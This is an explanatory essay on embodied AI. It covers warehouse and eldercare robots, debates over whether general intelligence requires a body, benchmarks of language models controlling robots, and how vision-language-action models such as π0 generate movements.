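# Robots in warehouses and eldercare: the case for embodied general intelligence and the safety questions

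## Embodied agents, general intelligence and the two workplaces

Embodied artificial intelligence is the study and building of AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a robot's body. It combines robotics, the building and control of robots, with machine learning, which produces programs that improve from data. Some researchers expect this work to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, while others expect AGI to come from software alone. Meanwhile, companies and laboratories are using robots, or trying to, in workplaces that are short of workers.

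In a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, a two-legged robot called Digit takes plastic totes off a wheeled cart and sets them on a conveyor or stacks them on the floor. Its manufacturer, Agility Robotics, reports in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025. In a replica bedroom, a larger robot called AIREC slides its arms under a medical mannequin (155 cm tall, 15 kg) on a hospital bed, lifts it, turns, and lowers it into a wheelchair. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) say they believe this is the first such transfer by a humanoid (a robot with a torso and two arms, on legs or wheels) without human intervention, though AIREC has not yet lifted a living person.

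### Sensing, deciding, acting

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot's body. A software agent acts only through computers, by writing text or code or by operating digital tools such as a browser or a database.

An embodied agent works in a loop. Cameras, joint sensors and force gauges take readings, a program chooses the next small movement, motors carry it out, and the sensors register what has changed, including changes the robot did not cause. AIREC's controller runs this loop 30 times a second in simulation. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, divide the loop into perception, decision, action and feedback, and describe two ways of building it. Engineers can write a separate module for each part, which makes faults easy to trace but limits the whole system to the performance of its weakest module. They can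 also train one "end-to-end" neural network to turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, but this needs far more data, and it is hard to see why the network acted as it did.

In *Physical AI*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) includes continuous feedback in its definition of "physical AI", a term it also applies to factories, infrastructure and automated laboratories, though it concedes that the field has not agreed on a definition. AIREC's bedroom demonstration does not meet this definition, because Miller and colleagues computed the movement in simulation and then played it back on the real robot "open-loop", without correcting it along the way. The same playback sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The trial showed that the robot's body can perform the lift, but the adjusting and recovering happened only in simulation.

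Engineers call the rule in the middle of the loop a policy. It turns what the robot senses into its next movement:

a_t = π(o_t)

Here o_t stands for the sensor readings at time t, a_t for the movement that follows, and π for the policy, today usually a neural network. The difficulty grows with the robot's degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways it can move. A simple hinge has one, but AIREC has 35, so its policy must produce 35 numbers thirty times a second. The simulated patient's body also bends at 15 joints. Drones and four-legged robots, which have given reinforcement learning some of its best-known successes, need only 6 to 12 degrees of freedom to move themselves.

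Imitation learning, one of the two dominant methods of training a policy, trains it to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Given the camera images from a demonstration, the policy learns to make the movement that the person made. The demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Teleoperation also lets a person take over when a robot gets stuck. Miller and colleagues object that a robot that reproduces one fixed demonstration cannot react well when a patient does something unexpected. This objection is fair for systems that replay a single recorded movement, but less so for policies trained on many varied demonstrations.

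Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy tries movements, a formula scores the results, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total score, called the reward. AIREC's reward rose as the robot brought its arms close to the right parts of the body, carried the body near a suggested path and placed it in the chair. Letting a robot learn this by trial and error on a patient would be unacceptable, so the team used simulation, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. The team ran 2,048 simulated bedrooms in parallel on one consumer graphics card and produced a competitive policy in about an hour.

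Simulations leave out some of what happens in the real world. In AIREC's simulated bedroom, the wheelchair stayed in place however hard the robot pushed on it. A real one would have tipped over, so the team had to remove those forces before the lift could work. Roboticists call the difference between performance in simulation and on a physical machine the sim-to-real gap. According to NVIDIA, which supplies Agility Robotics' main simulator, the company partially checks for this gap by running the same policy in a second simulator that computes contact differently and looking for cases where the policy fails. For Digit, Agility Robotics combines conventional hand-designed control with teleoperated demonstrations, reinforcement learning and simulation. Miller and colleagues also regard these methods as complementary.

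### What the word "robot" covers

Much confusion about robots comes from using one word for machines with very different kinds of control.

Fixed automation repeats a movement that an engineer specified in advance. Between 2006 and 2015, three Japanese robots, RI-MAN, RIBA and TWENDY-ONE, demonstrated bed-to-chair transfers of people, which AIREC has yet to do. They followed predefined trajectories, and a caregiver stood by to lift the patient's legs or adjust for the patient's height.

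Learned but narrow control handles variation within one task. In simulation, a single AIREC policy transferred bodies weighing 11 to 33 kg, following much the same path with each and adjusting its joint movements to the weight. The policy cannot be used for anything except that transfer.

General-purpose control would let one system do many unrelated tasks, including ones it was not trained for. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) defines five levels from narrow to general, modelled on those for self-driving cars. A level 1 robot can do a single task, such as grasping, in unfamiliar surroundings. A level 2 robot can break an instruction into steps that use a fixed set of skills. Level 3 covers substantially different kinds of task, though not reliably when they are new. Level 4 covers a broad range of unseen tasks, and level 5 covers nearly everything people might want done in daily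 life. Wang and Sun placed the robots of May 2025 between levels 1 and 2. That assessment is now well over a year old, but the scale is still useful for judging what a given demonstration proves.

Agility Robotics calls Digit a "general-purpose humanoid". The company defines the phrase by the robot's shape, with two legs, two arms and a torso, suited to buildings designed for people. A body like that could in principle do many jobs, but whether it does them depends on how it is controlled. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5* reports that the current model, Digit 4, has mostly handled totes.

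### What would count as general intelligence

Definitions of AGI disagree about physical work, and a good part of the argument over bodies turns on this.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but leaves open whether that work includes moving totes or lifting patients. A system with no body could qualify if work done at a computer makes up more than half of all economic value; otherwise, some robots would have to be included. In *Position*, which proposes a scale of "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suggest that OpenAI did not have physical work in mind, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, because a company can give up a line of research for many reasons without changing its definition of AGI.

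Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition of AGI. They rate systems on performance and generality. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill: a "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. They define generality over "non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI, both because most existing definitions concern cognitive tasks and because robots lag behind software. The second reason seems to me a weaker basis for a definition, since it describes the state of technology rather than the meaning of intelligence.

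Other definitions require a body, at least implicitly. Morris and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tests of general intelligence, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

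Forecasters tend to define AGI by non-physical work instead. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters in April and May 2026. The institute specified a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and 2050 as the median date if they do. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares researchers' predictions using a similar definition, which covers "purely cognitive labor". Neither definition covers warehouse hands or care assistants, so a forecast of AGI by 2050 in this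 sense is not a forecast that a robot will be able to get someone out of bed by then.

### Three claims about bodies

Three claims about bodies and general intelligence need separate tests:

- The necessity claim: an AI system cannot reach general intelligence without a body.
- The useful-route claim: work on bodies is a good way to reach general intelligence, though perhaps not the only way.
- The software-first claim: general intelligence will arrive in software, and robots will benefit from it afterwards.

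The claim that AGI needs a body is trivially true if AGI must by definition do physical tasks such as cooking. A more interesting version holds that even purely cognitive abilities, such as planning or understanding cause and effect, cannot become general in a system that has never acted in the world. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) come close to this version in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, which lists embodiment and symbol grounding (linking words to the things they stand for) among the problems that language models must solve to reach human-level general intelligence. Their argument relies on human cognition as the model to copy, and by embodiment they partly mean the capacity to feel, which a robot arm does not supply. Morris and colleagues leave bodies out of their definition but allow that acting in the world may be necessary for some of the knowledge that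 cognitive tasks require.

Jiang and colleagues call embodied intelligence the most promising path to AGI, because an agent that acts receives feedback from its surroundings and can adapt to it. They also call real-world interaction "essential", which repeats the claim that embodiment is necessary, but an argument that bodies help does not establish that AGI requires them.

The software-first claim fits the lag that Morris and colleagues observed in 2023. Its proposed mechanism is that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, build on advances in language and image models. The claim is compatible with the useful-route claim, since bodies might help without being the fastest way, but it contradicts the necessity claim. A single software agent that had general cognitive ability and had never acted through a body would show that the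 necessity claim is false.

### Why warehouses and eldercare

A warehouse operator can adapt the workplace to suit the robot. Totes come in standard sizes, managers can move shelves and mark out aisles, and the public stays outside, as can staff. Digit was still working in areas without people in July 2026, according to Begeek's *Agility Robotics défie Tesla avec son hub géant à Fremont*. Clubic describes physical barriers between the robot and employees, which the next model, Digit 5, is meant to make unnecessary. NVIDIA's promotional account describes the robots as working "alongside human crews", which should not be taken to mean that people and robots share an aisle. An arrangement that works at one site can also spread to others. GXO, the logistics firm that runs the Georgia site, has more than 1,000 facilities, and Agility Robotics (2026) says that Digit will start at two more of them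 in early 2027.

Eldercare allows little of this. No barrier can separate a robot from the person it is lifting. That person may be frail or have a tremor or spasm during the lift, and patients differ in size and weight. AIREC's motors limit it to about 35 kg, less than almost any adult weighs. Success is also harder to measure. A warehouse can count totes, but a transfer that ends with the patient in the chair may still have hurt or frightened them.

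Hoists can already transfer people, but Miller and colleagues argue that one mobile humanoid could serve many caregiving tasks and accompany a person beyond the bedside. That advantage depends on general-purpose control, since a humanoid that can only transfer people competes directly with the hoist. The two workplaces are therefore a good pair for testing claims about general intelligence. Narrow control may be enough in a warehouse, where people can arrange the building around the machine, and success there would then be weak evidence of general intelligence. In a private bedroom, the machine has to handle much more itself.

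Advocates in both fields point to a shortage of workers. Agility Robotics cites "persistent labor shortages" in logistics without giving a number. Miller and colleagues cite staffing shortages in care, also without a count of unfilled posts, and a projection that people aged 65 or over will make up nearly a quarter of the world's population by 2100, and more than 35% of Japan's. The projection indicates how many people may need help, but the shortage of workers will also depend on pay, migration and working conditions. Those conditions include bed-to-chair transfers, which are among the most physically hazardous tasks that care staff perform.

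## Does general intelligence require a body?

Digit and AIREC have bodies but are not generally intelligent, so a body is not enough. The necessity claim is that no AI system can be generally intelligent without one. Its defenders argue from the meaning of symbols, how intelligence develops, and the known examples of intelligence. These arguments have different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

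### Meaning and the senses

A large language model, a neural network trained mostly to predict text, learns the word "red" from the words around it, while a child also sees red things. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked the more general question of how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

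Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words the learner cannot read. According to *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), he compared this to a merry-go-round.

Harnad's proposed solution to the symbol grounding problem starts with the senses. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises it, a system first forms "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of what reaches its sensors. It then reduces these to "categorical" representations, which keep only what it needs to tell one kind of thing from another. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, which the system can combine to build the rest of language. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

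As an argument for bodies, this becomes:

1. A generally intelligent system must understand what its symbols mean.
2. Symbols defined only by other symbols mean nothing to the system, so some of them must get their meaning from perception and action.
3. Perception and action require a body.
4. Therefore, general intelligence requires a body.

Harnad was writing about symbolic AI, in which programs apply rules to symbols that people have defined. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes these systems from neural networks. Critics have extended Harnad's argument to language models. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, for example, hold that word meaning must be based on perception and action in AI systems as well as in people.

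The philosopher David Chalmers attacks premise 2. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, calls his target the sense-thought thesis: thinking requires having had, at some time, the capacity to sense. He defines sensing generously, so that any input from outside, any sensory experience or any picture-like representation counts, as do the senses of one's own body. He then imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any of these. His argument runs as follows:

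1. A pure thinker is conceivable. There is no apparent contradiction in a system that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. What is conceivable is possible, unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No such reason is known.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and thinking does not require sensing.

Chalmers devotes most of his argument to premise 3. Some psychologists hold that every concept is partly made of sensory material, and some philosophers hold that every thought depends on the environment, the body or action. Chalmers replies that some thoughts plausibly depend on these things, but that it is much less plausible that all do. It is hard to see, for example, how the thought that two plus two is four depends on the body. He admits that this is not conclusive, since someone might still discover a hidden link between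 thought and sensing.

Language models receive text, so they are better placed to think about things in the world than a pure thinker, which has no senses. In Chalmers's view, a system that reads that Obama was president of the United States and comes from Hawaii could come to think about Obama, as newspaper readers do who have never met him. The name has a causal history that leads back to Obama through other people, whose senses provide the grounding.

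Chalmers argues that thought is possible without senses, which is a much weaker claim than that general intelligence is possible without them. His argument is a strong reply to the view that a system without senses can understand nothing, but a weaker reply to the view that it cannot understand enough. He accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp red, painful or loud, and perhaps not space either, and that it would not know how to ride a bicycle.

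Premise 3 has a simpler flaw. A wall-mounted camera connected to an image classifier can do the sensing and sorting in Harnad's proposal, but it cannot move anything. Many commercial language models now accept images as well as text, so if perception is enough for grounding, these models already have some. To conclude that grounding requires a robot, a defender has to show that acting on the world matters too.

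### Coping first, reasoning later

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built small mobile robots that had no central model of the world. He stacked simple controllers in layers. The lowest kept the robot from hitting things, the one above made it wander, and a higher one sent it to explore. Each layer connected sensors fairly directly to motors. Brooks reasoned that a robot that can look at the world has little need for a stored description of it, which would soon be out of date.

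In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks supported this approach with an argument from evolution. Animals that could move about, perceive their surroundings and stay alive took billions of years to evolve, whereas people have had writing for only about five thousand years. He concluded that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an agent can move and react, and that AI researchers should have started with movement and perception instead of chess and logic.

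Hubert Dreyfus had already attacked the same researchers on philosophical grounds in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that skilled people mostly do not apply rules; a good driver sees what the situation calls for because of bodily know-how that no list of facts can capture. Jiang and colleagues place the psychologist Linda Smith's 2005 "embodiment hypothesis" in the same tradition. It adds that infants learn how objects behave by touching and handling them, and that their thinking develops out of this.

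Together these views give a second argument for the necessity claim:

1. In evolution and in childhood, abstract reasoning grows out of coping with a changing environment.
2. A machine that skips the coping will get at best a brittle imitation of the reasoning.
3. Only an agent with a body can learn to cope.
4. Therefore, general intelligence requires a body.

Jiang and colleagues also credit Alan Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* with the view that machine intelligence must develop through physical engagement with the world, but the report gives that view little support. Turing did think that letting a machine with cameras and wheels roam the countryside was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine. But he also thought it too slow and impractical, and proposed trying a "brain" with almost no body on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, which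 is close to a list of what language models are now good at.

The best reply is to premise 2. Engineers do not have to build two abilities in the order that evolution produced them. A language model starts with a written record of what many people learned by coping, and it may not need to repeat their experience. Chalmers suggests that training on text may supply much of the background Dreyfus had in mind. He cites findings that brief further training can adapt a text model's internal representations to controlling a body.

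Brooks's career also counts against the optimistic half of his timetable. He co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaners have navigated millions of living rooms without leading to machines that reason. Still, the background that a model picks up from text could turn out to be thin, and the way to test this is to have a model control a robot.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained out of reach. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has refined seeing and moving for so long that people use these abilities without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because people are not especially good at it.

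Current models show the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, briefly had the highest average score on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that needed precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

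Moravec's paradox doesn't show that reasoning depends on movement, though people often cite it as evidence that intelligence requires a body. If anything, it shows that the two can develop separately, because machines got good at reasoning while remaining bad at movement. It also shows that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, so a system could be a first-rate lawyer long before it could fold a towel. The paradox describes a gap at a given time and gives no reason to expect the gap to last.

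### One planet's examples

The argument from existence needs less theory:

1. Every agreed example of a generally intelligent agent has a body.
2. A feature that every known example shares is probably necessary.
3. Therefore, a body is probably necessary for general intelligence.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues hypothesize that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though it may not be sufficient. Drawing on an August 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI, they call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role. They also see an evolutionary continuity between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and that of people.

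Humans are an existence proof that general intelligence can occur in a body, but they don't prove that it requires one. Premise 2 needs that stronger claim, and the examples are too closely related to support it, because they all evolved on one planet. They also all have cells, need food and eventually die, yet few people would consider those traits necessary for AGI.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes the problem as a sample of one and proposes a filter for it. A property counts as a requirement only if any system without it, whatever the system is made of, would fail across a substantial range of domains. Bakshi still counts symbol grounding as a requirement under this filter, so accepting the filter does not commit anyone to disembodied AGI. Oddly, one of Bakshi's reasons is that an agent whose symbols are not connected to the shared world could not legally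 be a witness or make a contract. Grounding may be a good requirement for witnesses without being a requirement for intelligence.

Fellous and colleagues also define intelligence more broadly, as adaptive behaviour that allows an organism to learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Octopuses are strong evidence under that definition, but the definition already contains much of the conclusion, since organisms have bodies.

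### Paralysis, blindness, simulation and the vat

"Body" can mean limbs, senses, physical matter or just a steady exchange with some environment. Unusual cases help to separate these.

Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease of the nerves that control muscles, may never crawl or walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested children and adolescents with the disease in a 2002 study and found that their intelligence was in the normal range. This is good evidence that general intelligence does not require extensive physical exploration. It does not show that a mind can do without a body, because these children see, hear, feel and move a little, and other people bring objects and experiences to them. Chalmers knows of no human born without any working sense, bodily senses included, and thinks that such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think.

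People blind from birth are a test of premise 2 of the grounding argument. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to name an object's usual colour, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups judged, for instance, that two examples of a natural kind are more likely to share a colour than two examples of a manufactured one, even for objects the experimenters had invented. The blind participants had evidently learned a working theory of colour from conversation.

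Chalmers expects that a system with language but no senses would similarly know how colours relate to one another and to things, but not what red looks like. He cites studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained on text arranged colours in nearly the same structure as models that also process images. The comparison with blind people is limited, however, because they have four other senses to build on and a text model has none.

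People who think general intelligence requires a body disagree about whether a simulated body counts. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on its environment, with feedback, and keeps an identity over time. By that standard, AIREC's policy had a body while it was being trained in simulation, and so does a character in a video game. This makes the claim that intelligence requires a body much easier to believe, but the claim is no longer a reason to build robots, because a company could meet the requirement with simulations run in a data centre.

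Anyone who insists that general intelligence requires a physical body has to name something that such a body provides and no simulation could. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier pointed out in 1999 that a body's shape, weight and friction help control it, but a simulation can include those too. The immovable wheelchair in AIREC's training was a fault in one simulator that others need not share.

Philosophers have long imagined a brain in a vat, kept alive while a computer feeds its nerves the signals that a body would send. A brain taken from an adult would presumably go on thinking, and Chalmers's phrase "having had the capacity to sense" allows for this. A brain that had always been in the vat is a better test of whether intelligence requires a body. If the computer responded to its motor signals with suitable sensations, the brain would have a simulated body, and there is no obvious reason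 it would be less intelligent than a brain with a real one. If the computer sent no signals, probably no mind would develop.

Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson argued in 2010 that a vat able to nourish a brain, regulate it and respond to it from moment to moment would in effect be a body. Their argument is reasonable for brains, which depend on blood and hormones, but it is a stretch to call a computer program's power supply a body.

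### An interactive test without a body

Reasoning tests such as mathematics problems are only weakly relevant to these arguments, because neither Brooks nor Dreyfus denied that machines could do formal work. ARC-AGI-3, a test designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, is more relevant. It is a set of unfamiliar, abstract, turn-based environments, similar to small video games. An agent has to explore each one, infer its goal, build a model of how it works and act on that model. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

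Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the test in the same way. With a different harness, which lets the model keep its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the gap between the two shows how much a result can depend on memory rather than reasoning. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

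The result is still awkward for the argument from coping. Much of what a body was meant to teach is how to work out, in an unfamiliar place, what one's actions do and what one is supposed to do. Astra did this by turning each environment into compact logical rules, written in a shorthand it developed for the purpose. Brooks wanted to do without this kind of internal description.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the environments are turn-based, so nothing changes while the model is thinking. Second, OpenAI promotes Astra as a model that can operate a computer, and under the broad definition of Fellous and colleagues, a cursor on a screen is arguably a simple simulated body.

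### Language models in charge of robots

Physical tests tell a less flattering story. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office and asked them to deliver butter. The robot has no arms. The model chooses simple commands, such as driving a certain distance, going to a point on a map, taking a photograph or sending a message, and conventional software does the rest. Clumsy hands therefore cannot explain a failure. (The robot's base, as it happens, is made by iRobot.)

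Three people did the same tasks through a web interface, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Best model's success rate | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
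| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

No single model was best at everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average among the models, 40%, compared with 95% for humans. Each model had five attempts at each task, so one lucky run could add 20 points to its score on that task. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the 60% score for route planning to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through the walls until the robot drifted close enough to its destination.

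The failures are close to what Dreyfus would have predicted. One model sent a message that the butter had arrived, then drove the robot away six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up. Another tried to take the robot down stairs until the team told it that it had wheels. The first mistake was about people and the second was about the robot's body, and avoiding them requires no dexterity.

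A modest amount of robot training did not help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for "embodied reasoning", averaged 27%. This result may not count against such training, because Gemini ER 1.5 responds about as fast as Google's smaller Flash model, so the comparison may have been between a small model with the training and a large one without it.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones have been tested on other robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a broad set of trials in *Claude plays robotics* that July. Models directing a simulated arm in kitchen tasks succeeded between 0 and 5.5% of the time. None of them got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. On a real four-legged robot, no model completed one loop of an office corridor. In another trial, a model saw its target reflected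 in a glass door and headed for the door.

Small aids made a big difference, however. When Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move over the camera image to ask what was at a given point and how far away it was, its success on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading helped the models find their way. Much of their trouble apparently came from losing track of where things were, including themselves, and a simple instrument can supply some of that information without years of bodily experience.

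Within weeks, Astra did much better in a test by Robocurve, an independent evaluator, in which models had to control robot arms directly and place a block in a bowl. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%, but Astra stops for seconds at a time to think, which rules out most practical work, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. On a harder task in the same evaluation, Astra succeeded in only two of 20 attempts, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*.

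The same article describes a system from Stanford and Caltech in which Astra directs a real humanoid. In a kitchen it had not seen before, the robot searched its stored images for someone's medication, opened the right drawer and handed over the tablets. Astra decided what to do and where, and a laptop calculated the arm's movements. The demonstration covers two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, so it doesn't show that the system would work in a care home, but finding the drawer took the kind of everyday reasoning that Butter-Bench's models often got wrong.

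The newest scores are from late November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested nine language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, compared with 46.1 for the original GPT-6 Astra. All nine models navigated a warehouse perfectly, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

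The remaining failures look more and more like Moravec's gap. Models have improved quickly at deciding what a robot should do but are still poor at physical tasks such as grasping a sock. This makes useful household robots less likely soon, but it gives little support to the claim that general intelligence requires a body, which would need evidence that models fail at thinking as well as at handling objects.

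### Facts and definitions

People who accept every number above could still disagree about whether a model like Astra could ever be AGI, because they may define AGI differently and no experiment will settle which definition is correct. Mumuni and Mumuni include sensorimotor control among the abilities that a practical AGI system needs, so the laundry example counts against AGI under their definition. It is irrelevant under the definition used by Morris and colleagues, which does not require sensorimotor control.

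Fellous and colleagues distinguish "simulated" general intelligence, which they think language models may already show, from "actual" general intelligence. This distinction, too, is factual only if the simulated kind would fail at something the actual kind can do. The dispute over whether a text model really understands "red" is similar. If AGI is defined by performance, an incomplete understanding of red matters only where it leads to mistakes.

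If Dreyfus was right that general intelligence requires a body, systems without bodily experience should keep failing at certain tasks that need no physical skill, however much text and computing power they get. One such task might be noticing that a chair is empty and asking where its owner has gone. If models trained without any robot data caught up with people on tasks like that, Dreyfus's claim would lose most of its factual support. It would gain some support if only robot-trained models caught up. Making this comparison requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which the companies that build the strongest models mostly keep secret.

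## How one model learns to control a robot across many tasks

In Butter-Bench, a language model picked simple commands and conventional software moved the robot. Vision-language-action models remove most of that division of labor because a single neural network outputs the movements. Developers hope that, with enough varied training, one such network will be able to control many robots in many tasks.

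Google set the pattern in July 2023 with RT-2, training a model that already handled text and images to generate robot actions directly (Lee 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Lee calls this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the 2020 language model that could do many different tasks without separate training for each. By Lee's account, it took another five years to get from GPT-3 to powerful software agents, which suggests that comparably capable robots may also take years.

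### From an instruction to joint angles

Suppose that someone tells a robot arm to "put the cup in the bin". Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence that would handle the instruction as follows:

1. Two or three cameras take pictures, and sensors measure the angle of each joint.
2. Encoders turn the pictures, the words and the joint angles into tokens. A token here is a list of numbers that stands for a patch of a picture, a piece of text or the robot's posture.
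3. A vision-language model processes the picture and word tokens together. It has already trained on images and text from the web, so it can connect the word "cup" with the part of the picture that shows one.
4. A smaller network, the "action expert", combines the result with the joint angles and outputs a "chunk" of 50 movements. Each movement is a list of target positions for the joints and the gripper.
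5. The motors carry out the movements, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

At π0's top speed of 50 movements a second, one chunk lasts a second. The vision-language model, Google's PaliGemma, has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the action expert has 300 million. Both are small compared with chatbot models. Black and colleagues chose PaliGemma partly because it is small, since a robot cannot wait long for its next movement.

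The same network can control different robots because every movement is a list of 18 numbers, enough for the largest machine in the training data, which has two six-jointed arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down. For a smaller robot, the unused numbers are set to zero.

Starting from a vision-language model seems to help. Black and colleagues also trained a version without one, and it was much worse at following instructions such as which object to pick up next. Even step-by-step commands from a human expert helped it little. This supports the idea behind the software-first claim, that progress in language and image models carries over to robots. But the version without a vision-language model was also smaller, with only 470 million parameters, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of size from the effect of the earlier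 training.

### Two ways to produce a movement

RT-2 predicted movements as a language model predicts text, one token after another. Its developers divided the range of each movement, such as how far the hand travels left or right, into 256 intervals and gave each interval its own token. This made it easy to reuse a language model, but predicting one token at a time is slow. A full chunk for π0's largest robot contains 50 × 18 = 900 numbers, which would require 900 predictions in a row at one token each. OpenVLA, an open model that uses such tokens, did badly when Black and colleagues tested it, which they attribute to its inability to output chunks.

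π0 uses flow matching instead, a method related to the diffusion models that generate pictures. It produces the whole chunk at once by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into a movement.

Training uses recorded demonstrations. Let A be the chunk of movements in a demonstration, ε an equally long list of random numbers ("noise"), and τ a number between 0 and 1. The training program mixes the two:

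A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

When τ is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when τ is 1 it is the demonstration. The network v receives the mixture together with the observation o, meaning the pictures, the instruction and the joint angles. It has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration, which is A − ε. Training reduces the average squared error, or loss:

L = average of ‖v(A_τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

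(Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their own rule for producing movements needs the opposite sign.)

On the robot there is no demonstration to aim at. The program draws fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the direction that the network predicts:

A_(τ+0.1) = A_τ + 0.1 × v(A_τ, o)

If a joint should turn to 0.8 radians and the noise is −0.2, the right direction is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. Each of ten steps adds 0.1, which brings the value from −0.2 to 0.8. In practice, the network's estimate of the direction changes from step to step, so the path from noise to movement may curve.

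The random start lets the network produce more than one way of doing a task. Some demonstrators will have reached for the cup from the left and others from the right. A network that learned the average of their movements would drive the gripper straight into the cup. With flow matching, some random starts lead to an approach from the left and others to one from the right.

Developers now use both methods together. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Physical Intelligence model that learns to predict movements as tokens during training but moves the robot by flow matching. Training also keeps the action expert's errors from altering the vision-language model, because such changes could damage what that model had learned from the web.

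### Slow reasoning, fast movement

A robot can take a few seconds to work out where a bin might be, but it has to tighten its grip on a slipping cup much faster. Most current systems therefore run a slower model for reasoning and a faster one for movement, though they divide the work between the two differently.

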